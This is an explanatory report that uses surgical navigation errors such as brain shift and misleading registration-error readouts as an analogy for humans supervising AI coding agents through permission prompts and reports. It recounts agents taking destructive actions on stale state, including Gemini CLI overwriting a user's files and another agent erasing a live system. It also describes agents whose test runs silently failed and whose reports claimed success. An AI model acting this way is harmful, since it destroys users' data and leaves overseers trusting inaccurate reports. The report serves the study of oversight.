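# What erroneous surgical navigation teaches about human oversight of AI agents

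## How surgical navigation works and what supervising an AI agent involves

Surgical navigation shows a surgeon where an instrument is inside a patient. A camera tracks the instrument, and a computer draws its position on a scan of the patient. According to the review *Surgical advances in the management of brain metastases*, navigation of the brain without a frame bolted to the skull dates from 1986. Surgeons now also use navigation in the spine, the sinuses and the base of the skull. The technique is useful because much of what a surgeon must avoid is hidden behind bone or under healthy tissue. Its weakness is that the position on the screen can be wrong by several millimetres while the screen looks the same as when the position is right.

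An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to work on a task over many steps. The supervisor is the person responsible for noticing and stopping the agent's errors, and is often also its user. Supervisors too work largely from a screen, reading the agent's reports about files and machines they may never inspect themselves.

Surgeons have used navigation since the 1990s and have measured its errors in detail, whereas coding agents came into wide use only in the mid-2020s. This report compares the two because surgical navigation has been used and studied for longer. The comparison is an analogy, so applying any finding about surgeons to people who supervise AI agents requires separate support.

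### One navigated operation

Before surgery to remove a brain tumour, for example, the patient has an MRI scan, which staff load into the navigation computer. The scan provides a three-dimensional picture of the head but doesn't show where the head is in the operating room. Registration supplies that position by computing the alignment between the images and the patient's body on the operating table.

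To compute it, the system needs points, called fiducials, that someone can find both in the image and on the patient. *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration* (Mongen and Willems, 2019) describes operations in which staff stuck five to seven adhesive markers to the scalp the day before surgery and then made the scan, so that the markers appeared in the images. In the operating room, a clamp held the head still while the surgical team touched each marker with a tracked pointer. The computer then had two lists of the same points, one in image coordinates and one in room coordinates.

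The computer uses these lists to calculate a rotation R and a shift t that bring the points as close together as possible. It usually does this by minimising the sum of the squared distances |R·pᵢ + t − qᵢ|², where pᵢ is a marker's place on the patient and qᵢ its place in the image. The fit is rigid, so the computer can turn and slide one coordinate system onto the other but can't stretch or bend either. This assumption works well for the skull but less well for the brain, which moves once the surgeon opens the skull (brain shift). Some systems also display a measure of how well the points fit, which is not the same as the error at the tumour.

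*ReMIND* (Juvekar, Dorent and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of images from 114 brain operations in Boston, describes registration without adhesive markers. The team touched the root of the nose and the outer corners of both eyes, then collected a dense set of points on the skin, which the software fitted to the skin surface in the scan. The surgeon judged the result by eye and added points where necessary. Matching by skin surface avoids an extra scan, but in the eleven patients Mongen and Willems studied, its errors were about twice as large as those with adhesive markers.

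The system then tracks the instrument. The optical system in *The Impact of Operator Experience on the Accuracy of Neuronavigation Systems* is typical. It has a two-lens infrared camera, a probe with reflective spheres, a workstation, and a reference frame, which is a small rigid object with its own spheres. In Boston, the team fixed this frame to the head holder. Because the table or the camera may move during surgery, the computer calculates the instrument's position relative to the frame. The alignment holds as long as the head and frame move together.

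The cross-hair on the screen is the end of this chain. In simplified notation:

cross-hair position = M · F⁻¹ · T · tip

"Tip" is the distance and direction from the instrument's spheres to its point, calibrated beforehand. T is the position and orientation of the instrument as the camera measures them, F is the same for the reference frame, and M is the registration. T and F change many times a second, while M usually stays fixed. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* presents a design for spinal surgery in which the system computes the registration during set-up and stores it, after which only the live positions of the frame and instrument update the display.

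No term in that product measures the tissue under the instrument. The cross-hair marks the tip's true position if all four terms are right, but the software draws it just as sharply when one is wrong. If an assistant's elbow turns the reference frame by one degree relative to the skull, the cross-hair will be off by about 2.6 millimetres for an instrument 15 centimetres from the frame. The camera still tracks every sphere, and the picture still moves smoothly with the surgeon's hand.

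Stogowski, Adamski and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive, CT Neuronavigated Posterolateral Pedicle Screw Placement in Upper Cervical Spine*, warn that a shift of the frame by a few millimetres can create a "false sense of security", since instruments may look correctly placed on the screen while they are off target. They screwed their frame to one of the vertebrae under repair and took a new CT scan of each guide wire before inserting a screw over it. In 51 patients, the scans led them to correct five wires. They do not attribute those corrections to a moved frame, so the corrections show only that navigated placement sometimes needed correcting. Their warning rests instead on how the system works and on earlier literature. But instruments are more likely to knock a frame that stands near the operating site, according to a finding by Rivkin and colleagues cited in *Computed tomography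 and structured light imaging guided orthopedic navigation puncture system*.

Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues (2013), in *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy*, measured the error directly in 55 consecutive patients, repeating the check at set moments after registration. The mean error at the start was 2.9 mm. Attaching the surgical drapes added 2.7 mm on average, attaching skin retractors 1.2 mm and opening the skull 1.0 mm. The added error also grew with time, from an average of 1.3 mm after half an hour to 4.4 mm after five and a half hours. The team took these later readings at points on the head clamp and on bone, so the added error came from ordinary steps of the operation disturbing the alignment, not from movement of the brain.

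### One task of a coding agent

A coding agent writes and changes software. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one example, and its documentation describes the steps at which a person can intervene. In the invented task that follows, a supervisor types an instruction telling the agent to fix a monthly report that leaves out customers who joined on the last day of the month.

The agent begins by reading the program, its tests and its settings. Anthropic lets it read files in the working folder and run read-only commands without asking for permission. The model then generates every later step partly from the text the agent has read. That text is a copy, so if a colleague later edits one of the files, the copy doesn't change until the agent reads the file again.

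The agent then makes a plan. *Choose a permission mode* describes a Claude Code mode for this, in which the agent explores, asks clarifying questions and writes a plan file but does not edit the source code. In the invented case, the plan might be to change one comparison from "before" to "on or before", add a test and run the whole test suite.

As the agent edits files and runs commands to carry out the plan, the supervisor gets permission prompts, which are requests to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. In the manual mode described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the tool stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, this means developers can't start a large task and leave it running, and some turn the checks off altogether. Auto mode is a compromise in which a second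 AI model reviews the actions in the supervisor's place. Anthropic lists some actions that no mode approves automatically, though users can turn off one of those prompts. A rule that forbids a particular tool applies even when the other checks are off.

The task ends with a written report that the agent found the faulty comparison and changed it, and that all tests pass. The model that did the work also writes this report, from the same stored material. If the tests ran against an outdated copy of the program, the agent would still report, just as confidently, that all tests pass. This follows from how such tools work, but only measurement can show how often it happens.

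### The parts side by side

| Role | Surgical navigation | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the work changes | The patient | The computer system: files, databases, running services |
| Stored description | The scan | The agent's stored information: file contents, command output, instructions |
| Link from description to reality | Registration, kept valid by the reference frame | Whatever ties that information to the present state, such as which folder or database a name refers to |
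| What the person sees | The cross-hair on the display | Messages, permission prompts and the final report |
| Who must notice an error | The surgeon | The supervisor |

The comparison depends mostly on the link between the agent's information and the real system. For example, the settings file may name a test database, but someone may since have pointed that name at the live one. The agent's information would be accurate as far as it goes, and each command it proposes would be sensible for a test database. The supervisor would see the expected name in the prompt and notice nothing wrong. This closely resembles the slipped reference frame. In both cases, the description and the reasoning from it are good, but the link between the description and the real thing has shifted.

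The match is looser than it looks in the table. Registration is one stored transformation, and a surgeon who doubts it can redo it. An agent's link to the system consists of many separate assumptions about folders, versions, accounts and names. Most are unwritten, and a supervisor cannot re-establish them all in one step.

### Automation bias and complacency

A wrong display does harm when a person relies on it. Automation researchers call one kind of reliance automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of other available evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes the two forms of this bias from studies of airline pilots in the 1990s.

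An omission error is a failure to act because the system has not flagged a problem. For example, a pilot on autopilot might not correct a drift in altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter disagrees with the flight plan. A commission error is following wrong guidance. In a simulated engine fire, 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not burning when an automated checklist advised it, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

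Doctors make commission errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and gave wrong suggestions on 12 of the last 40 images, so the figures show how strongly suggestions can influence radiologists but do not estimate error rates in a clinic.

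Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the system. A surgeon who follows a misplaced cross-hair while a recognisable structure in view contradicts it commits such an error, but a surgeon deep in uniform tissue, with nothing else to go by, has only received wrong information. By inference, a supervisor who approves a harmful command shows automation bias only if the prompt or an open log showed the problem. Training people to be more vigilant can help only when such evidence is available to them.

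Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring the system so little that its failures go unnoticed. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias describes what the person then does or fails to do, though the two overlap. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence, which they consider close to complacency, and strong when the person knows of that evidence but follows the system anyway.

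Surgeons' own reports show signs of both complacency and automation bias. For *Automation in Surgery*, Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues surveyed 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals. Most said that they rechecked the system during long operations, but 42 said that they made no further checks after the initial calibration, which fits complacency. Fifteen said that they would follow the navigation even against their own assessment, which is strong automation bias. On average, the surgeons were also very confident that they would quickly notice a malfunction. The gradual losses of accuracy that Stieglitz and colleagues measured are a reason to doubt that confidence. The survey team treats these questionnaire answers as a first screening.

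Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Some describe it as a mental shortcut, because following the machine takes less effort than searching for evidence. Others attribute it to excessive trust in the machine. If the problem is effort, contrary evidence should be easy to see, but if it is misplaced trust, users need experience of the system's failures.

### Who decides and who acts

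In 2000 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided what automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A machine can perform each to a low or a high degree. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues place navigation at a low to medium level of information automation. It helps the surgeon acquire and analyse information about the instrument's position, and leaves every decision and cut to the surgeon.

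The coding agent in the invented task performs all four. It reads the files, finds the fault, chooses the repair and carries it out. In manual mode, the permission prompt appears after the agent has decided what to do but before it acts, so the supervisor only approves or rejects the agent's decision. The developer determines how much of the supervisor's role remains. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that the same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels. A surgeon using navigation remains an operator throughout. A supervisor who answers prompts is roughly an approver, and one who turns on auto mode moves towards being an observer.

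This difference limits how far surgical findings apply to AI agents. Even within surgery, Bahner-Heyne and colleagues left open whether their results would hold for systems that also take over decisions and control. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, report that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. A permission prompt presents the supervisor with a specific action. If the pattern carries over, supervisors of agents are more exposed to automation bias than surgeons are, but that is an inference from other kinds of automation.

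### What the two cases must share

The analogy between surgical navigation and supervising an AI agent is informative where the same mechanism produces the error in both. Surface similarities, such as watching screens, working under time pressure and depending on software written by others, predict very little, and navigation's specific figures in millimetres and percentages do not apply to agents. A navigation system stores a description of the patient, and a link ties that description to the patient's actual body. The display depends on both, so a fault in the link makes the display wrong while it still looks normal. Where an agent's report depends in the same way on a link that can fail unseen, there is reason to expect that studying the report alone more closely will not expose the fault, and that the evidence has to come from outside the chain that produced the report.

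Some agent errors do not involve this mechanism. An agent may report that all tests passed when its own record shows that two failed. The link to the system is intact, but the report does not match the record. Supervisors can catch this error by reading the record, though doing so would not reveal a slipped frame or a redirected database name.

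## Brain shift: when the image no longer matches the patient

The brain hardly moves while the skull is closed. *Full-field MRI measurements of in-vivo positional brain shift* describes scans of eleven young adults lying face down and then on their backs. Turning over moved the structures that surgeons target by 0.52 to 0.77 mm. But to reach a tumour, a surgeon has to remove a piece of skull and cut the dura, the tough membrane that encloses the brain. The brain can then move by a centimetre or more, while the navigation computer still shows the scan from before the operation.

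### Why the brain moves, and how far

The brain normally floats in cerebrospinal fluid, so it sags when fluid drains through the opening in the skull. It can also swell. *Importance of Veins for Neurosurgery as Landmarks Against Brain Shifting Phenomenon* reports that this sometimes happens shortly after the surgeon opens the dura. It also lists changes in the brain's blood volume, which depends on carbon dioxide levels and on drugs such as anaesthetics, steroids and mannitol. Removing a tumour leaves a cavity, and nearby tissue moves into it.

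The review *Intraoperative Imaging Modalities and Compensation for Brain Shift in Tumor Resection Surgery* reports that the brain typically moves a few millimetres after the surgeon opens the dura, with maximums of 10 mm and 13.4 mm in the studies it covers. The brain then keeps moving slowly. Once the surgeon starts removing tissue, the movement depends on how much is removed, and the largest value in the review is 23.8 mm. In *Quantification of, visualization of, and compensation for brain shift*, Nimsky (2000) measured the brain's deformation with an MRI scanner in the operating room and attributed the falling accuracy of navigation during surgery to increasing deformation.

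Brain shift is hard to predict from a patient's notes. The review reports no significant correlation with age, mannitol dose, carbon dioxide pressure, earlier surgery or radiation therapy. This is a little surprising, since mannitol and carbon dioxide are also listed as causes. They may have an effect that is too small to show up among the differences between operations.

The brain also moves unevenly, with the midline moving much less than the surface. *Measurement and analysis of brain deformation during neurosurgery* (2003) found that deeper structures move too, and not always in the direction of gravity. An estimate of the tumour's movement based only on the surface's movement can therefore be wrong.

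### Why the display looks normal

Maurer, Hill and colleagues (1998) noted in *Investigation of intraoperative brain deformation using a 1.5-T interventional MR system* that every image-guided neurosurgical system they knew of assumed that the head and its contents were rigid. The rigid registration described earlier makes the same assumption. When the brain sinks, the skull, head clamp and reference frame stay in place. The system's measurements are all still correct, so it cannot detect the error from them.

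Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the system locates the instrument's tip to within 1 mm and that the surface of the brain has sunk by 8 mm since the scan. The surgeon rests the tip on the surface. The computer correctly places the tip about 8 mm below the surface's original position, but the old scan shows brain tissue there. The cross-hair therefore appears 7 to 9 mm deep in tissue that the tip has not entered, and it looks as precise as before. Improving the tracking to 0.5 mm would only narrow the range to between 7.5 and 8.5 mm.

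At the surface, a surgeon can see that the tip is resting on the brain and not inside it, but deeper down there may be nothing to compare with the display. Suppose the scan shows the top of a tumour 20 mm below the original surface, and the tumour has since sunk by 3 mm, to 23 mm. A surgeon who follows the display will stop 3 mm short. A surgeon who makes the obvious correction, adding the 8 mm error seen at the surface, will aim for 28 mm and go 5 mm too deep, which is worse than the original error.

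Accuracy checks on bone do not reveal brain shift either. *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching* (2024) reports navigation error in 22 patients, measured by touching small screws in the skull. This is a good test of whether the scan lines up with the skull, but the measured error would be the same if the brain lay 8 mm lower.

### The same problem in the spine

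Vertebrae are rigid, but they move relative to one another. If the reference frame sits on one bone and the surgeon works on another, the system can track the frame perfectly and still show the instrument in the wrong place.

Fan, Mirza and colleagues (2022) deliberately created this mismatch in six whole pig cadavers for *Accuracy of Stereovision-Updated Versus Preoperative CT-Based Image Guidance*. They CT-scanned each animal on its back with the lower spine strongly arched, then turned it over for the operation and fixed the frame to the pelvis. One experienced surgeon then placed 68 screws. For half, a commercial navigation system used the original scan and aligned the whole lower spine as one rigid body. For the other half, it used a version of the scan that a computer had adjusted, vertebra by vertebra, to match photographs of the exposed bone. The surgeon did not know which version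 guided each screw and was told to follow the display and suspend clinical judgement.

At markers that the alignment had not used, the average error was 8.37 mm with the original scan and 2.81 mm with the adjusted scan. The original scan also led to one severe breach in each animal, in which the screw broke through the inner side of the bone by 4.5 to 14 mm. No screw placed with the adjusted scan did this.

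These figures show how large the error can become but give little indication of how often it occurs in patients. The team deliberately exaggerated the movement, changing the curve of the spine by an average of 48 degrees. They also point out that a surgeon using normal judgement would typically have noticed the worst breaches from the screw's track before placing the screw. Surgeons who need high accuracy commonly register each vertebra separately, a precaution the experiment did not test. Several members of the team hold patents on the photographic method.

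### New images and computed corrections

The most direct remedy for brain shift is to scan the patient again during surgery. MRI shows the brain in its new position, but Fan and colleagues note that few hospitals have a scanner in the operating room, instruments must be compatible with it, and metal in the surgical field distorts the image. The brain also keeps moving, so a new scan starts to go out of date at once and a long operation may need several.

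A CT scan in the operating room realigns the navigation image with the skull. In the 22 patients with screws in the skull, registration by CT had an average error of 1.0 mm, compared with 6.6 mm for matching the skin surface. The average error with CT rose to 2.9 mm after draping and 4.1 mm by the end of surgery. In one patient, the error jumped by 21 mm after draping, most likely because staff had remounted the reference frame incorrectly. The surgical team noticed and stopped using navigation. If all 22 patients were measured again after draping, this patient accounts for about half of the average rise at that stage. The hospital needed a special operating room with a scanner on the ceiling. The software merged the new CT with the earlier MRI, so the detailed image of the brain was still the old one.

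Ultrasound is cheaper and faster than MRI, but its images are noisier. Software can use them to shift and bend the original scan. The review *Brain Shift in Neuronavigation of Brain Tumors* lists Canalini and colleagues' results on two collections of stored images. In one, the misalignment was about 3.5 mm both before and after tumour removal. Correction reduced it to 1.4 to 1.6 mm before removal, but only to 2.1 to 2.3 mm afterwards. In the other, 2.5 to 3.0 mm remained after correction.

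A computer can also estimate the movement of tissue that no instrument has measured. Dartmouth's *Estimation of Intraoperative Brain Deformation* describes a method in which ultrasound and cameras record how far some parts of the brain have moved, a mechanical model of brain tissue estimates how the rest has moved, and the software produces an updated MRI for navigation. In *More accurate neuronavigation data provided by biomechanical modeling instead of rigid registration*, Garlapati, Roy and colleagues (2014) compared a mechanical model with rigid alignment in 33 cases, using scans from before and during surgery. They rejected the hypothesis that fewer than a quarter of patients would benefit from the model (p = 0.02). The model helped most where opening the skull had caused large deformations. The study compared images, so it does not show that patients did better.

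The liver is harder still because it has no fixed bony landmarks and few surface features, and it moves with every breath. *Comparison of manual and semi-automatic registration in augmented reality image-guided liver surgery* attributes about 7.5 mm of its system's error to motion and deformation, and describes soft-tissue models as complex and computationally demanding. The instruments usually record only part of the organ's surface, so the model has to infer the rest. Many methods now attempt this, so Heiselman, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested three rigid and five deformable ones on the same data in *The Image-to-Physical Liver Registration Sparse Data Challenge*.

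A corrected image can be wrong without any sign of it. An updated MRI looks like a scan even where the computer has estimated the position of the tissue. The correction can also go out of date during the operation. In the pig experiment, the photographic correction took 10 to 15 minutes, about as long as ordinary registration, and the team did it only once, at the start. Among the screws placed with the corrected scan, later ones tended to break through the bone more (a correlation of 0.37). There was no such trend with the original scan. Further movement of the spine during the operation would explain this, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

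### How an agent's information goes out of date

An AI agent's stored information can stop matching the real system in at least three ways.

In the simplest case, someone changes a file after the agent has read it. If the agent then writes its own version back, it may erase the other person's work. Some coding tools guard against this in ordinary program code, rather than relying on the AI model to remember. The tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) records when the agent read each file. If the file has changed since, the tool rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule that the agent must read the whole file before changing it. Such a rule covers the agent's editing tool, but it would probably not stop a shell command from overwriting the same file.

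An agent may also act as if a failed command had worked. Programs usually signal success with the exit code 0 and failure with another number, but the code can be wrong. In *Obsidian CLI*, a user of the note-taking program Obsidian reported that its "move" command returned 0 even when the destination folder did not exist and nothing had moved. The user found the fault while running AI agents in an automated workflow.

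An agent can hide a failure by the way it runs a command. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction file, a text that tells agents how to work on the project, contained an outdated test command. The test program found no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second program that shortens long text, so the shell reported that program's success instead of the error. In 19 of 40 runs with Anthropic's Sonnet model, the first check of the repair ran no tests. In this experiment, the outdated commands did not affect whether the agents fixed the bug. But the finished work showed no sign of the problem, which is worrying for a supervisor. In four of the tasks, all 15 Sonnet runs produced an identical change to the code, whether or not the command was current.

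Lastly, summaries lose details. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long tasks the software replaces older material with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which this had happened. One AI model extracted 269 constraints users had stated, and another checked whether the next summary still contained them. The summaries had dropped 19% of them. Requests for features nearly always survived, but the summaries lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A supervisor who says "don't touch the billing code" at the start of a session is relying on an instruction about what to leave alone.

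Summaries can also add inferences. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent cannot tell which entries in a summary were observed and which the summarising model inferred. In 29 of the 35 failed runs it analysed, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, now has the model check each summary for missing important information. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found no other agent in its sample that did this. Because a model also writes the summary, the check may overlook the same information.

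### The Gemini CLI file loss

On 21 July 2025, Gemini CLI lost a set of files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises the analysis Gupta published four days later.

Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder while inside it, and sensibly proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. According to Gupta, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed.

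The damage came from a rule of the Windows "move" command. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If the destination does not exist, the command treats the name as a new name for the file. With three invented files, the sequence runs like this:

| Command | What the agent's record implies | What is on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Create folder "new" | An empty folder called "new" | No such folder |
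| Move A to "new" | The folder holds A | A is now a file called "new" |
| Move B to "new" | The folder holds A and B | B is now the file called "new", and A is gone |
| Move C to "new" | The folder holds A, B and C | C is now the file called "new", and A and B are gone |

Each command was reasonable for anyone who believed the folder existed, but it destroyed the previous command's result. Gupta found out only after looking for the folder. When the agent tried to move the files back, it found none and reported that it had lost the data.

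Gupta blamed the agent's failure to check its work by reading the disk after writing to it. Listing the folders after the first command would have shown that "new" was missing while all the files were still safe. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents published the same month, includes this kind of failure and gives no points to an agent that carries on as though an ineffective action had succeeded.

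Unlike brain shift, where the patient changes after the image is taken, this mismatch arose because the agent's record of the disk changed while the disk itself stayed the same.

The evidence for this sequence of events is Gupta's account. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* treats it as an allegation and links to Gupta's bug report and a log of the session. One incident can show how such a loss happens, but not how common such losses are.

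Fortune (2026) reported a later case in which a configuration error on a user's new laptop left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent erased the live system. The user, Grigorev, recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support and wrote afterwards that letting the agent both make and carry out the changes had removed the safety checks.

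### How often agents act on outdated information

The most direct measurement comes from *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a workplace where a record changes after the agent has seen it but before the agent acts on it. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the session's location changes without notice. In the other, it approves an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changes. The agent could return to the original page at any time.

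The experimenters varied what the agent saw just before its final action. In some runs it saw nothing extra, and in others the screen displayed the current value. The clinic task had a third version, which showed a reminder to check and a link to the record but not the current value.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 correct | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
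| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The same model failed every clinic booking and passed every insurance claim when it saw nothing extra. One likely reason is that the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contained no such hint. The samples are small, and only the clinic result remained statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the paper. Still, the gap between 2 and 15 correct bookings is large. A reminder that the information might be old did little, while showing the current information on the screen nearly solved the problem. If this carries over to surgery, which nobody has tested with this design, a warning that the brain may have moved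 would help much less than an updated image.

Other tests support the general finding less directly. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 227 tasks in which some event upset the plan partway through. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of them. The paper lists acting on outdated state as one of three recurring errors, but the score also reflects failures to find a new plan, and developers have since released stronger models. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested what models remember about their users and found that they often accept an outdated assumption when the user's question contains it. This suggests that a supervisor who is wrong about the current state of a system can't count on the agent to say so.

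Agents do sometimes recover. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a series of file deliveries by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in which the correct destination changed without notice. At first the model's saved notes still listed the old folder, but two tasks later it checked the available evidence, corrected that entry and left the five valid ones alone. It then used the corrected note for five more deliveries. Its instructions were to reuse its notes unless it saw evidence that they were out of date.

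### Reading the current state before an irreversible action

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a new scan is a fresh check of the real system just before an irreversible action. Claude Code does this for one group of commands. Many programmers use git to store successive versions of a project. Changes not yet saved to git exist only in the working files, and the command "git reset --hard" discards them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that, in auto mode, the reviewing model now receives the current output of "git status", which lists files with changes not yet saved to git, before such a command runs.

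This reading comes from the repository, so it does not depend on what the agent remembers. If a colleague has edited a file since the agent last looked, the edit appears in the list. The reviewer also sees the reading when making the decision, the arrangement that worked best in the clinic task. Anthropic does not report how much this one change reduced losses.

Surgery and software differ most in how hard it is to get current information. Another scan requires expensive equipment, causes a delay and, with CT, exposes the patient to more radiation, so surgeons have good reason to ration scans and tolerate some error between them. A git status check usually takes less than a second and harms nobody, so software could run one before every destructive command. The difficulty of checking therefore cannot explain why agents act on old information. In the clinic task, the agent could have reopened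 the page with the correct location at any time.

A fresh reading of a file is also exact, whereas a corrected brain image may still be 2 mm out. But the reading can become outdated much faster. Another program can change the file in the instant between the agent's check and its next action, while the brain moves over minutes and hours. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this interval between check and action as a security weakness. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of runs with the weakness only from 12% to 8%.

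The reading also has to measure the right thing. A surgeon who orders a new scan knows to check whether the brain has moved. For an agent, the safety of a deletion depends on many separate facts, and git status covers only the files in one repository. It would not have shown Grigorev's agent which of two cloud systems was live.

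## Registration error: a reassuring number that does not measure accuracy at the target

After registration, many navigation systems show a number in millimetres that measures how closely the markers in the scan line up with the markers on the patient. It does not measure accuracy at the tumour, which is away from the markers, but a surgeon who reads 0.7 mm may well assume that the cross-hair is accurate to 0.7 mm. *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) quotes the neurosurgeon Gene Barnett, who found these displays "seductive" because the cross-hairs are crisp and the error appears in tenths and hundredths of a millimetre. Fitzpatrick's group at Vanderbilt University worked out much of the theory behind the number.

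### Three errors and two formulas

The fiducial localization error (FLE) is the distance between a marker's measured position and its true one. It arises because nobody touches the exact centre of a marker with a pointer, and the software that finds the marker in the scan is slightly off too. Since the true position is unknown, engineers estimate FLE from repeated measurements.

The fiducial registration error (FRE) is the distance that remains between matched markers after registration. Systems usually report it as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared distance. The target registration error (TRE) is the distance between where the system places a point other than the markers and where that point really is.

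TRE at the tumour is the error that can hurt the patient, but a team can measure TRE directly only where it knows the true position, as *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* points out. Every registration produces an FRE without extra work, and the review *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* calls FRE the only accuracy indicator a team can measure at that stage.

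MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a course page from University College London, gives the standard approximations:

mean FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × FLE²

mean TRE² ≈ (FLE²/N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

FLE² is the average squared localization error and N is the number of markers. The principal axes are three perpendicular lines that cross at the centre of the marker set and follow its natural directions, such as its longest one. For each axis, d is the target's distance from it and f is the root-mean-square distance of the markers from it. So d is large when the target is far from the middle of the markers, and f is large when the markers are widely spread.

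The formula for FRE follows from counting coordinates. Four markers have 12 coordinates, and each can be slightly wrong. A rigid alignment has six adjustable quantities, three for the shift and three for the rotation, so the fit absorbs six of the 12 ways in which the markers can be wrong. On average, half of the squared error remains as FRE. The absorbed half shifts and rotates the whole image slightly, which causes the error at the target.

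In this example, four markers sit at the corners of a pyramid with four equal faces, and the FLE is 1 mm. The target is about 122 mm from the pyramid's centre, placed so that d is 100 mm for every axis. The table compares two sizes of pyramid and adds a case with eight markers.

| Markers | f on each axis | d on each axis | Expected FRE | Expected TRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, placed 100 mm apart | 50 mm | 100 mm | 0.71 mm | 1.1 mm |
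| 4, placed 40 mm apart | 20 mm | 100 mm | 0.71 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 8, spread as widely as the larger pyramid | 50 mm | 100 mm | 0.87 mm | 0.8 mm |

Moving the four markers closer together more than doubles the expected error at the target but leaves the expected FRE unchanged. Doubling the number of markers improves accuracy at the target but raises the expected FRE. The formula for expected FRE contains no distances, so it cannot reflect a poor layout. Barnett advised surgeons to use more markers, keep them far apart, avoid placing them in a line and centre them on the target. These steps reduce the error at the target without lowering the expected FRE.

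### Why a lower FRE does not mean a better registration

Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved that FRE does not indicate accuracy at the target, even when the marker layout is the same every time. If two patients have markers in the same places, and the display reads 0.4 mm for one and 1.0 mm for the other, the lower reading is not evidence that the first registration is safer.

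The proof applies to a given system with a given level of normally distributed localization error. If the errors are much smaller than the distances between markers, then to first order every measure of how well the markers fit is statistically independent of TRE. Fitzpatrick also simulated the exact problem, without that approximation, and again found no correlation. The fit absorbs part of the localization error, which moves the image, and leaves the rest as mismatch between the markers. With random errors of this kind, the two parts vary independently, so a small mismatch doesn't indicate how far the image has moved.

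In the example with four markers, FRE varies by chance between about 0.3 and 1.1 mm in 95% of registrations. A surgeon who repeats the registration until the displayed FRE drops from 1.0 to 0.4 mm has, on average, not improved accuracy at the tumour. Fitzpatrick concluded that surgeons should stop using measures like FRE to judge an individual patient's registration.

The fit at a single marker can be even more misleading. *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration* (Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer, 1998) found that accuracy is generally worst near the markers that fit best. A marker far from the others strongly influences how the fit rotates the image. The rotation brings the image close to that marker's measured position, including the measurement error, so the marker appears well aligned while the tissue beside it is not.

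The proof does not strictly apply if localization errors are biased or are larger at some markers than at others, as they may be in practice. MPHY0026 lists this complication and still strongly advises against using FRE as an indicator of accuracy.

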